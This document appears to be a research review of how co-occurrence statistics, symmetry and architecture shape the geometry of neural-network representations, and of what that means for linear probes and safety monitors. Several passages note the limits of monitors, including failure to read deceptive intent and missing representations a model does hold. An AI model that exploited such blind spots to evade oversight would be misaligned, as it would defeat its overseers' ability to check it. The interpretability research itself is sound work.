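In group theory, unlike in neural networks, a representation assigns a matrix to each transformation in a group, so that carrying out two transformations in a row corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In the season example, moving forward by one season rotates the first two coordinates by 90 degrees and flips the sign of the third. The space therefore splits into a plane and a line, each of which is mapped to itself. The plane doesn't split further, because a 90-degree rotation maps no line in the plane to itself. Pieces that cannot split further are called irreducible representations, and they are the building blocks of the ways a group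 can act on a vector space. Over the complex numbers, the plane does split, into the two waves from the derivation above. For cyclic groups, the complex irreducible representations are the Fourier modes.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the argument from cycles to any finite group, and to continuous ones such as the rotations of a sphere. They assume that M* stays the same when a transformation g acts on both words:

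M*_(gx, gy) = M*_(x, y)

They prove that the coordinates of the word vectors are then entries of the matrices in the group's irreducible representations, each multiplied by a constant. The symmetry determines which shapes are possible, and the constants, which depend on the text, determine which of those shapes are large enough to remain in a model with limited dimensions.

For points on a sphere, the theorem gives spherical harmonics, which are the sphere's equivalent of waves. The three of degree 1 are the x, y and z coordinates, so plotting them gives a sphere. The five of degree 2, the seven of degree 3, and so on vary more finely over the surface.

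### Months, chords and stars

Storan and colleagues tested the theory on three families. For the months, they used 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average for each distance explained 87% of the variation in the entries of M* (R² = 0.87), so the symmetry is approximate but strong. The median angle between neighbouring months on the main circle was 31 degrees, close to the 30 the theory predicts. Most of the 19,115 occurrences of "may" were the verb, and filtering these out raised the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions from 0.90 to 0.96.

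The second family is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Its symmetry group contains transposition, which moves every note by the same interval, and inversion, which turns a chord upside down, swapping major and minor. The symmetry explained 82% of the variation in M* with only 19 free parameters, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for major and one for minor chords. In the strongest plane they form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. The fit is 0.98 in that plane and falls to 0.94 and 0.80 in the next two.

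The star example comes from *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026), which gave seven open models prompts asking what lies near each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, a linear fit could predict the position of an object left out of the fit, with a median error as low as 12 to 21 degrees. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and, in five of the seven models, found higher-degree harmonics as well as the sphere, in roughly the predicted order.

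| Family and source | Average cosine with prediction | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Months, Wikipedia text | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Chords, Bach chorales | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Chords, activations of ChordBERT (a small transformer) | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Sky objects, activations of Mistral Large 2 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Sky objects, four stargazing guides | 0.55 | 0.22 |

For the three text sources, Storan and colleagues computed the vectors directly from M*, so the shape follows from the theorem if the matrix has the symmetry. The evidence from these sources is therefore how symmetric the statistics are. For the two transformers, they had no matrix of training statistics and checked the symmetry in the activations. This shows that the activations have the predicted form, but not that the training text caused it.

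Storan and colleagues try to close this gap with stargazing guides, which are the weakest part of the case. They started with 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence tracked distance in the sky. In the Wikipedia sample, the correlation was only 0.01. So texts with the right statistics exist, but the researchers had to select them. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind would match the fit seen in Mistral Large 2. A large model may well have been trained on that much stargazing prose, but this is a guess without access to its training data.

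### Taking out the direct evidence

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on how often months occur together. The months still formed a circle, in the right order, after that information was removed. The paper describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the change was made to the co-occurrence matrix instead of the text. Karkada and colleagues set the entry for every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only as often as chance predicts, and computed new 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

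Other words still carry the information. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words, together with the months, were enough to recover the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough, as expected, since they have no season.

This happens because the eigenvalue of a seasonal pattern grows in proportion to the number of words that share it. The edit changes only 12 × 12 entries, however large the vocabulary is, so with enough seasonal words it hardly moves the leading eigenvectors. The result also depends on limiting the number of dimensions. Vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce every entry of the matrix would reproduce the zeros too, but 1,000 dimensions can capture only the broad patterns.

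This makes the theory a more convincing account of real models, which learn from messy text. It also means that a model may represent a relation even if a developer filters explicit statements of it out of the training data.

### How far the argument reaches

All the proofs concern word embedding models, where each word has a single vector. A transformer's activations depend on the whole preceding text, and nobody has derived their geometry from co-occurrence. But when Karkada and colleagues measured activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they found the circle of months, the curve of years and the expected slow variation across a map of US states. They suggest that pairwise statistics remain influential because language models learn them first and build more complex knowledge on them.

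The theory does not match real models and data exactly. When the prompt is only "May", the month sits off the circle in every layer of Gemma. When the prompt makes clear that May is a month, the distortion fades from layer to layer, which a fixed vector could not do. The tokenizer also affects the geometry. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar activations, and its strongest pattern among the states separated one-token names from two-token names. Real matrices also have many negative eigenvalues, which the simplest version of the theory excludes, so it usually predicts the relative sizes of the waves correctly but not their absolute sizes.

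Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the approach beyond cycles and maps to nested categories, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They assume that words closer together in the tree of categories co-occur more often. It follows that the leading eigenvectors first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They found this order in word embeddings and in the unembedding matrix of Gemma 2B, but the proof again covers only the word embeddings.

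Such shapes can also come from sources other than co-occurrence. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks, where 10 + 5 = 3) develop circles even though their training data contain no such correlations. In that case, the task itself is cyclic.

For oversight, the bigger limitation is that the theory only covers concepts expressed by a family of words with a known symmetry among them. Deceptive intent has no such family of words, and there is no obvious set of transformations that turns one deceptive plan into another and leaves the statistics unchanged. Even a good theory of words such as "lie" and "trick" would describe how a model represents deception as a topic, but a monitor has to detect whether the model is deceiving someone. So the theory makes no predictions yet about the features that safety monitors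 most need to read.

The sky results also show that someone using a monitor could easily miss a shape and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the information. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found almost no trace of the sphere in the eight strongest directions when they used more general prompts, such as ones about who discovered a star. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the sphere was barely readable even with the right prompts, yet the model could place over 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked for their coordinates.

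### What is left for architecture

Co-occurrence statistics determine only the dot products between word vectors, which rotations leave unchanged. The data can therefore arrange the vectors for the months in a circle, but whether that circle lines up with particular neurons depends on the activation function and the optimiser.

The network's width also matters because it limits how many waves a model can keep. A narrower network isn't always harder to read. In Karkada and colleagues' comparison, low-dimensional word embeddings reflected the geography of the US states more faithfully than higher-dimensional ones because they dropped more of the noise.

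Architecture can also affect whether a probe can use a pattern already present in the data. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors for numbers contain repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined. The same periods appear in the raw frequencies of numbers in text. But a linear probe for a number's last digit scored 85 on a transformer (0 is chance and 100 is perfect) and stayed at chance on an LSTM, an older recurrent design, trained on the same text. Adding residual connections to the LSTM helped. The data also mattered, since the transformer's score fell to 29 when the team replaced the numbers in each text with numbers from another text.

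Comparisons of released models can't separate these causes. In Storan and colleagues' analysis, angular distance in the sky explained 58% of the variation in activation similarity for Qwen3-235B but only 7% for gpt-oss-120b. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so this design alone can't explain the gap. They also differ in training data, tokenizers and much else.

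A fair test of architecture therefore has to hold the text and the tokenizer fixed. When a family of concepts has a known symmetry, researchers can also compute the expected shape from the text before training a model. If two architectures produce that shape, this is weak evidence that either design makes representations especially easy to read. Better evidence for an effect of architecture would be differences in how cleanly the shape appears, which layers it appears in, and how many directions a probe needs to read it.

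## Does building in a symmetry make representations easier to interpret?

Language models learn the cyclic order of the months from text. An engineer can also build a symmetry into a network's layers, so that the network has it before training and cannot lose it. Part of the geometry of the activations is then known in advance, which should make them easier to read. How much easier depends on what the design fixes.

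### What equivariance guarantees

Take a row of four pixels whose ends join, so that a pixel pushed off the right end returns on the left. A convolution computes every output pixel with the same weighted sum of nearby input pixels. A simple blur, for example, adds half of each pixel's own value to a quarter of each neighbour's:

- (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes (2, 1, 0, 1)
- (0, 4, 0, 0) becomes (1, 2, 1, 0)

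Shifting the input one place to the right shifts the output one place to the right. This is equivariance, the property that transforming the input transforms the representation in a known, corresponding way. For a layer f and a transformation g,

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

The transformation can take a different form on each side, such as shifting pixels in the input and rotating a pair of numbers inside the network. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same, f(g · x) = f(x). The sum of the four pixels is invariant because it is 4 before and after the shift.

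Equivariance greatly reduces the number of free weights in a layer. In *Equivariant neural networks and piecewise linear representation theory*, Gibson, Tubbenhauer and Williamson (2024) consider linear maps between n-by-n images whose opposite edges are joined. A general map has n⁴ free weights, while an equivariant one has n². For a 10-by-10 image, equivariance reduces the count from 10,000 to 100.

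### Blocks and Schur's lemma

Four pixels in a ring have the same symmetry as the four seasons, so every image splits into the same irreducible representations, with a constant part, a part in the rotating plane and an alternating part:

(4, 0, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 1) + (2, 0, −2, 0) + (1, −1, 1, −1)

The blur keeps the constant part, halves the part in the plane and removes the alternating part:

(2, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, 0, −1, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 0)

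Schur's lemma explains why nothing passes from one block into another. By the lemma, an equivariant linear map between two irreducible representations is either invertible or zero. If such a map A sends a vector v to zero, it also sends every transformed copy of v to zero, because A(g · v) = g · A(v) = 0. The vectors that A sends to zero therefore form a subspace that the group maps to itself, and the only such subspaces of an irreducible block are zero and the whole block. The same reasoning applies to the set of vectors that A can produce. So A is either zero or both one-to-one and onto, which makes it invertible.

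An invertible equivariant map can only connect blocks that transform in the same way. Real layers have many channels, so they contain many copies of each type of block. An equivariant linear layer can mix copies of the same type, but it cannot move information between types.

Nonlinear functions can mix the blocks. Applying ReLU to each pixel is equivariant, because a shift only reorders the pixels. But it turns (2, 0, −2, 0), which lies entirely in the plane, into (2, 0, 0, 0), which has a part in every block. It turns the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) into (1, 0, 1, 0), which has no part in the plane. Gibson and colleagues show that, leaving the constant part aside, a frequency can feed into its overtones, but they can't feed back into it. An analyst who studies a low-frequency function can therefore ignore much of the network.

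In the example, each pixel holds part of all three blocks, so the blocks don't correspond to single neurons, and the decomposition is little help to someone who inspects neurons one at a time. It is more useful for linear probes. If a probe's score must stay the same when the picture moves, Schur's lemma implies that the probe can use only the constant blocks.

### What the blocks leave open

A reader can learn from the design how a block transforms, but not which concept it represents. In a large image network, one block might encode the position of an edge and another the position of a face, and both would rotate in the same way when the picture moved. Researchers would have to tell them apart in the usual ways, by finding inputs that activate them, training probes and intervening.

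The design also doesn't show whether the network uses a given block of features. Lee, Galkin and Miret (2024), in *Deconstructing equivariant representations in molecular systems*, trained equivariant networks to predict the energy of small molecules. The features came in blocks of order 0 (single numbers that don't change under rotation), order 1 (vectors), order 2 and so on. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, the order-0 block was clearly organised, while orders 1 and 2 looked like noise. In a model with orders 0 to 4, replacing orders 1 and 2 with orders 5 and 6 cut the test error from 0.22 to 0.01 with about the same number of parameters. Energy doesn't change when a molecule rotates, so it is not surprising that the network could do without vectors. Still, it would have been wrong to assume that the network relied on directional information in the vector block.

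Some chemists suspect that equivariance has made models harder to understand. *Latent space design of interatomic potentials* (2026), a paper on models of the forces between atoms, lists imposed equivariance among the developments that have moved representations away from interpretable, physics-based design. But it also lists growth to millions or billions of parameters, which alone might explain the loss of interpretability.

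### Blocks that match concepts

Ideally, someone reading a representation would find colour in one block and position in another. Researchers call such a representation disentangled. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) uses symmetries to define this precisely. Its example is an object on a grid that can move horizontally, move vertically or change hue, with each of these wrapping round. The full group of transformations splits into three subgroups, one for each kind of change. A representation is disentangled with respect to that split if it divides into three subspaces and each subgroup changes only its own. One way to do this is to place each property on a circle with two coordinates, which takes six numbers. A change of hue then affects only the two hue coordinates.

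Here the blocks have names, but the person who split the group chose those names. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that the same group may split in ways that mix colour with position, and they leave finding a natural split to future work. Some properties cannot be separated at all. Rotations about three axes have to share a subspace, because turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result if the order is reversed. The definition also permits any basis within each subspace, so a disentangled representation need not line up with neurons.

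Could a network find the right split from unlabelled data? Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this is impossible without inductive biases. Suppose that two independent factors, position z₁ and size z₂, each follow the same bell curve and together determine an image. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

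u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A generator that converts u back to z before drawing produces the same images equally often, so nobody can tell from unlabelled images, however many there are, which pair is the real one. Yet changing only the position changes both u₁ and u₂. The theorem guarantees infinitely many such scrambled alternatives for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, not just for bell curves.

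Something other than the data must therefore favour the right factors, and architecture is one candidate. This is a good argument that architecture can matter, but it doesn't show which one to choose. An architecture could favour the scrambled factors just as strongly, and the training objective or a few labels could favour the right ones instead. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets, but all the models had the same convolutional architecture, so the experiments don't show which architectures help. Random seeds and settings such as the strength of regularisation seemed to matter more than the method, and the team could not identify the good models without labels. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the usual metrics do not always agree on which representations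 are disentangled.

### Putting the symmetry into the reading tool

An analyst who knows a symmetry of the data can use it even if the network's designer did not build it in. If the network responds differently to an image of a galaxy and the same image rotated by 90 degrees, an ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate dictionary entry for each orientation.

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by splitting the job in two. They train the autoencoder to give all rotated versions of an image the same feature strengths. Separately, they fit a matrix M that predicts how a rotation of the image changes the activations:

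activations(rotated image) ≈ M × activations(image)

The researchers first tried this on artificial activations with 16 dimensions and between 8 and 32 known features. As the number of features increased, the equivariant autoencoders recovered and detected them better than ordinary ones, even though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that the ordinary autoencoders learned entries that matched no real feature but helped reconstruct many different inputs.

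The advantage carried over to real networks. One task was to tell whether an image of simple shapes contained a given shape in any orientation, using reconstructions built from only four dictionary entries. With up to eight active entries per image and 90-degree rotations, the best equivariant version had an F1 score of 0.75 (1 is perfect), against 0.66 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same size. The equivariant versions also gave the most accurate probes for types of galaxy and blood cell. On two small networks trained on the shapes, they tended to reconstruct better than ordinary autoencoders of the same size, but their reconstruction was usually worse, so ranking the autoencoders by reconstruction error alone would often have favored the less useful one.

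For a monitor, the gain is smaller than it looks, because probes trained directly on the network's activations often did even better. The experiment also used ordinary networks, so it shows the value of a symmetric reading tool, not of a symmetric architecture. It does suggest one benefit of building the symmetry in, which is that an equivariant network's design gives the matrix M exactly. Erdogan and Lucic had to estimate M, and their estimate explained between 88% and almost 100% of the variation in the rotated activations.

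### Few direct comparisons

The obvious experiment is to train an equivariant network and an ordinary one on the same task and see whose representations are easier to interpret. Such comparisons seem rare, especially recent ones.

An older example comes from *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (2022), which compares an equivariant model with an ordinary one. Both learned to represent shapes on a 5-by-5 grid from training data that included only upward moves. A plot of the equivariant model's internal states shows the grid clearly, while the ordinary model's states collapsed into a degenerate arrangement. The test suits the equivariant model unusually well because its design supplied the directions missing from the training data. An ordinary model trained on moves in all four directions might have learned the grid too.

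The closest recent work, *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models* (2025), builds equivariant models to approximate the classification of handwritten digits. These models were less complex by measures the observer chooses, such as the number of nonlinear operations. A model with fewer operations may well be easier to follow, but the result doesn't show that probes are more accurate on it or that people understand it better.

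### Networks that learn the symmetry anyway

Building in a symmetry would matter less for legibility if ordinary networks learned the same structure from data. A theorem in Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), *Harmonics of Learning*, shows that under certain conditions they have to. It applies to networks that are invariant to a finite group, however they came to be so. In the simplest case, a neuron multiplies n inputs on a ring by complex weights w₀, w₁ and so on, adds the results, and applies an activation function. The theorem assumes that

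- the neuron's output does not change when the input shifts round the ring;
- shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the opposite way;
- two weight vectors of equal length that give the same function differ only by a complex factor of size 1;
- the weights are not all zero.

The weights must then form a Fourier mode. To see why, shift the weights by one place. The function stays the same, so the shifted weights equal the old ones times some factor ρ, which means that w_(m+1) = ρ w_m. After n steps round the ring we are back at the first weight, so ρⁿ = 1. The only solutions are ρ = e^(2πik/n) for a whole number k, which gives

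w_m = w₀ e^(2πikm/n)

With n = 4 and k = 1, the weights are (1, i, −1, −i). The image (4, 0, 0, 0) gives 4, and its shifted copy (0, 4, 0, 0) gives 4i. Both results have size 4, so an activation function that depends only on size acts on them in the same way.

For groups in which the order of transformations matters, matrices replace the complex factors, and irreducible representations replace the Fourier modes. If the weights of different neurons are also perpendicular and there are enough neurons, the weights together form the group's whole Fourier transform. An analyst can then work out the symmetry from the weights alone. Marchetti and colleagues trained small networks on pairs of signals related by a hidden transformation and recovered the full multiplication tables of groups with six and eight elements.

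The theorem is still far from covering a language model. It requires complex-valued weights and applies only to the first layer of a deep network, and Marchetti and colleagues leave attention as an open question.

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, extend the argument to every layer. If a network is equivariant from input to output, and its function determines its weights up to the known parameter symmetries, then each layer is also equivariant once inactive neurons are excluded. Mathematicians have proved the second condition for tanh networks, but only partly for ReLU networks.

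The choice of activation function made a visible difference in their experiments. The team trained small networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and, in the second half of training, penalised them for handling an image and its mirror image inconsistently. They then fitted a linear map to predict the activations for mirrored inputs, and measured its relative error:

| Network and first activation function | Error after that function | Error after the next linear map |
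|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, tanh | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Autoencoder, GELU | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Classifier, tanh | 0.077 | 0.054 |
| Classifier, GELU | 0.19 | 0.064 |

With tanh, many neurons came in mirrored pairs, which swap when the image flips. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, σ(x) − σ(−x) = x, so two neurons with opposite weights can pass a value through unchanged, and mirrored pairs are less necessary. Much of the symmetry becomes visible again after the next matrix recombines the values. The comparison covers only four small networks, but within each pair of networks only one activation function differed. It suggests that architecture can affect which layer a reader should look at, even when training encourages the same symmetry.

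*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) compares networks without assuming a particular rule for how activations transform. Its method checks whether the similarities between inputs stay the same after all the inputs have been transformed. On sets of points in the plane, an untrained network departed from a perfect score by 0.46. Ordinary training removed most of that departure, reducing it to 0.042, and training on rotated copies reduced it to 0.009. For a network with built-in symmetry, it was 0. Across six image and physics tasks, training on transformed copies usually helped, but not for adding colour to photographs, perhaps because colour depends more on texture than on position.

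A high score doesn't prove that the activations follow one particular rule, so built-in equivariance still gives a reader more certainty. But assuming the wrong rule can be worse than assuming none. In the same comparison, the exactly equivariant network came out as the least equivariant of the four on an older measure that makes a fixed assumption about the activations. Developers also have a reason to leave the symmetry out. Schlesinger and colleagues note that networks that learn it from transformed inputs, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3, can outperform equivariant ones that use the same amount of compute.

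### How far this applies to language

Language has few exact symmetries. Changing "dog bites man" to "man bites dog" changes who gets bitten. Attention alone can't capture this difference because it is equivariant to reordering tokens. Designers add positional information partly to break that symmetry. RoPE keeps a weaker symmetry, in which position affects the attention score between two tokens only through the distance between them. Other symmetries in language are only approximate. Renaming the characters in a story doesn't change the plot, but names carry associations with countries, periods and famous people.

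Large language models learn approximate equivariance for some families of words. For example, they represent the months on a circle, and moving forward in the year corresponds to rotating the circle. It is much less clear whether anything similar holds for whole sentences. Schlesinger and colleagues measured only images and physical data. The theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues does not cover the connections that let a layer add to the residual stream, and no one has proven the identifiability it requires for deep networks with softmax attention. Researchers could test this directly by renaming the people in a large set of prompts and comparing the activations layer by layer.

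A monitor mostly needs invariance. For example, a probe for harmful intent should give the same score when a user rewords a request or changes the names in it. Engineers could in principle build in exact invariance to swapping names from a fixed list. Paraphrasing is harder because no fixed, reversible operation turns every sentence into its paraphrase, so there is no group to build a layer around. The practical alternative is to train the probe on many wordings of the same request, which changes the monitor but not the architecture.

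## With the data fixed, does changing the architecture change what is learned?

Few developers build a symmetry group into a language model, but all of them have to choose how information moves between tokens and how the network turns its final activations into an answer. The part that moves information between tokens, called the sequence mixer, is attention in a transformer and a state that the network updates at every token in a recurrent network. Researchers can test how these choices affect representations by training different networks on the same task, ideally one simple enough to work out the geometry by hand.

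### Two ways to add on a clock

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. Trained networks often place the numbers on a circle, with a at (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers sit.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two algorithms that start from this circle. The Clock algorithm multiplies coordinates, which adds the angles:

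cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

The Pizza algorithm averages the two vectors instead. On an ordinary clock face, the numbers 1 and 3 sit at 30 and 90 degrees, so their average points to 60 degrees and has length 0.87. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4 on the clock, but their average points to 240 degrees and has length 0.5. Both averages lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides, so the network only has to identify the line. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t).

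Averaging fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both average to the centre, although one sum is 8 and the other is 10. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%.

The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer c:

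- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes a Pizza network less confident when a and b are far apart. Zhong and colleagues measured this with distance irrelevance, which is low when the score of the correct answer depends mostly on a − b. Another measure, gradient symmetricity, is high when nudging the vector for a changes the output the same way as nudging the vector for b.

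Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one that had uniform attention, which gives every token the same weight. The uniform model had a gradient symmetricity of 99.37% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, compared with 33.36% and 0.85 for the standard model. When they isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the uniform model's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. They confirmed what the feed-forward layer computes by listing its outputs for every input, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they did not explain how the layer computes it.

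Models that blended the two kinds of attention switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider models needed a larger share to switch. A small change in architecture thus seemed to produce a different algorithm, but this describes only a minority of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the paper leaves for future study.

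### One shape or two?

Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that both kinds of attention lead to the same geometry. They looked at what enters each hidden neuron just before the ReLU. Earlier work had found that this input is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are angles that the neuron learns. If the two angles are equal, the formula for the cosine of a sum turns this into

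(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

All neurons with the same w then depend on the same two numbers, the coordinates of the vector sum. Plotted together, their inputs form a flat disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the neurons depend on four numbers (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb), and the shape is a torus, like the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a linear projection of the torus. The circle that the Clock algorithm requires can't appear at this point under either assumption.

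The team downloaded a Clock model and a Pizza model from the 2023 study and plotted a group of neurons from each. Two directions accounted for over 99% of the variance in each group, as expected for a disc. A plain feed-forward network that adds the vectors for a and b gave the same result. A feed-forward network that places the two vectors side by side instead produced a torus, with about 25% of the variance in each of four directions.

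To check that these examples were typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. A neuron with equal angles is most active where a = b. They then measured the distance between the architectures' distributions of these pairs, using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance was 0.02 to 0.03 between uniform and learned attention, and 0.17 to 0.21 between either of these and the side-by-side network. When they counted the holes in each shape, in networks with up to three hidden layers, the two kinds of attention again grouped together.

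The reply doesn't show that uniform and learned attention compute the same thing. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the two 2023 measures and found that neither always distinguished models with uniform attention from models with learned attention. Yet the distance between the two groups on gradient symmetricity was 0.77, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference. The 2023 measures describe the path from the input vectors to the final scores, whereas the disc is a shape at one step along that path. The team suggests that learned attention acts as a weak nonlinearity that gives a few neurons direct access to a + b. Learned attention therefore seems to change the computation somewhat, but hardly changes the shape that a monitor would read in the first hidden layer.

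Whether the network adds the vectors or places them side by side matters more to a monitor. The vector sum is the same for (3, 8) and (8, 3), so no probe, however flexible, could tell from an exact disc which number came first. A torus represents the two numbers separately, so a linear probe could read each number's position on its circle.

### What a linear output layer guarantees

According to Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, linear probes succeed because of how transformers are built. Much of the communication inside a transformer goes through linear maps, such as the unembedding matrix and the value and output matrices in attention. Their theorem concerns any feature f that such a map can read. Formally, there is a weight vector w such that in every context c, with activation vector h(c),

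w · h(c) = g(f(c))

where g assigns a number to each value of the feature. The theorem concludes that the information about f in the activations lies in a subspace that is the same for all contexts.

The proof is that if f has the same value in contexts c and c′, then w · h(c) = w · h(c′), so w · (h(c) − h(c′)) = 0. The two activation vectors can therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The reading depends only on the component along w, and w is the same in every context. For example, if w = (1, 0), the states (3, 1) and (3, −5) both give 3 because they differ only in the second coordinate, which has zero weight.

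The theorem's conclusion adds very little to its premise that one fixed w works in every context, because the subspace in the conclusion can simply be the line through w. The theorem doesn't establish which features a transformer will make linearly readable, which is what someone building a monitor needs to know.

Not all components of a transformer read their input linearly, either. Suppose a feature is present when exactly one of two coordinates x and y equals 1, and absent when both are 0 or both are 1. No weighted sum of x and y separates the two cases with a single threshold, but two neurons can separate them, because ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) is 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise. A feed-forward layer could therefore use this feature even though no linear probe could find it in the layer's input. Saurez and colleagues accept that features acting through nonlinear operations,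 such as those that determine where a head attends, may be exceptions.

The premise does hold for the answer itself. If a network has a linear output layer and answers accurately, its final activations must encode the answer linearly, because the output layer is a successful linear probe. To see what happens without this constraint, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with a small nonlinear network in place of the linear output layer. They also trained a linear probe on the same activations without affecting the transformer.

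The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, and the probe reached about 20%. Guessing would give about 1%, so some of the answer was linearly readable, but most wasn't. The model's embeddings did not arrange the numbers in a circle. With other random seeds they did, and the probe succeeded in those runs.

This is good evidence that a nonlinear output allows solutions that a linear probe can't read. It doesn't show how common those solutions are, because Saurez and colleagues don't say how many seeds they tried. They also don't report a matching model with a linear output layer. Such a model would have had to make the answer linearly readable, but might have done so without a circle.

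Using a nonlinear output network might not reduce legibility much if the monitor could read the activations inside it. Such networks usually end in a linear layer, so the answer becomes linearly readable again just before that layer. A monitor that reads only the transformer's activations would miss it.

The same paper tests linear directions in language models by using a word's activation vector as a probe. The vector for "France", for example, should point in the same direction as the vector for a description of France that doesn't name it. In Llama 3 8B, the best attention head correctly classified 83% of the country examples among five classes, and 52% of sentences among six emotions. In GPT-2 Small, the best head classified only 17% of the emotion sentences correctly, which is chance. GPT-2 Small also has a linear output layer, so having one is not enough to make a concept readable in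 this way.

### Beliefs in transformers and recurrent networks

The modular arithmetic experiments mostly changed details of one small design. Replacing attention with recurrence is a bigger change. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers, plain recurrent networks, and two recurrent designs with gates that control what the state keeps (LSTMs and GRUs). All of them learned to predict the next token in sequences from artificial processes, for which the researchers could calculate the best possible predictions.

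One of these processes has three hidden states and emits the letters a, b and c. An ideal predictor can't see the hidden state, so it keeps a probability for each one and updates these after every letter. With the settings used in the experiment, the probabilities change like this:

- before any letter: (0.33, 0.33, 0.33)
- after "a": (0.85, 0.075, 0.075)
- after "ab": (0.36, 0.59, 0.05)

Each set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal that Riechers and colleagues call the belief geometry. To look for it in a network, they joined the activations from all layers into one vector and fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from that vector to the ideal probabilities.

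For both transformers and LSTMs, the similarities between the recovered beliefs matched those between the true ones with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. Plain recurrent networks and GRUs learned the same geometry. Untrained networks gave poor fits, so having many activations to fit with doesn't explain the result on its own. Two of the processes cannot be generated by any finite set of ordinary hidden states, but a three-dimensional state can generate them if it follows rules from quantum theory or a generalisation of it. The networks learned these compact descriptions as well.

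This is strong evidence that very different mixers can learn to track the same thing, but one monitor would not necessarily work on all of them. The researchers fitted a separate map for each network, so a probe trained on the transformer would not transfer to the LSTM. Each map also discards every direction it doesn't use, and the networks could differ completely in those directions. Riechers and colleagues also expect that the way an architecture carries out the updates will affect how it handles inputs unlike its training data, where a monitor may be especially important.

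### Storing several things separately

Real text depends on many things at once, such as topic, language and tone. A network could represent each of them separately or represent every combination. For two yes-or-no facts, storing them separately takes two probabilities, while storing the combinations takes four, any three of which determine the fourth because they add up to one. Separate storage needs fewer numbers but loses any correlation between the facts. If the facts are always both true or both false, with equal odds, the stored probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying them gives a one-in-four chance that both are true, when in fact both are true half the time.

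In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether small transformers store hidden processes separately or store their combinations. They ran five processes side by side and merged the five outputs into a single token, giving 432 possible tokens with no visible division into five parts. Each process needs two dimensions, so storing them separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while storing their combinations takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

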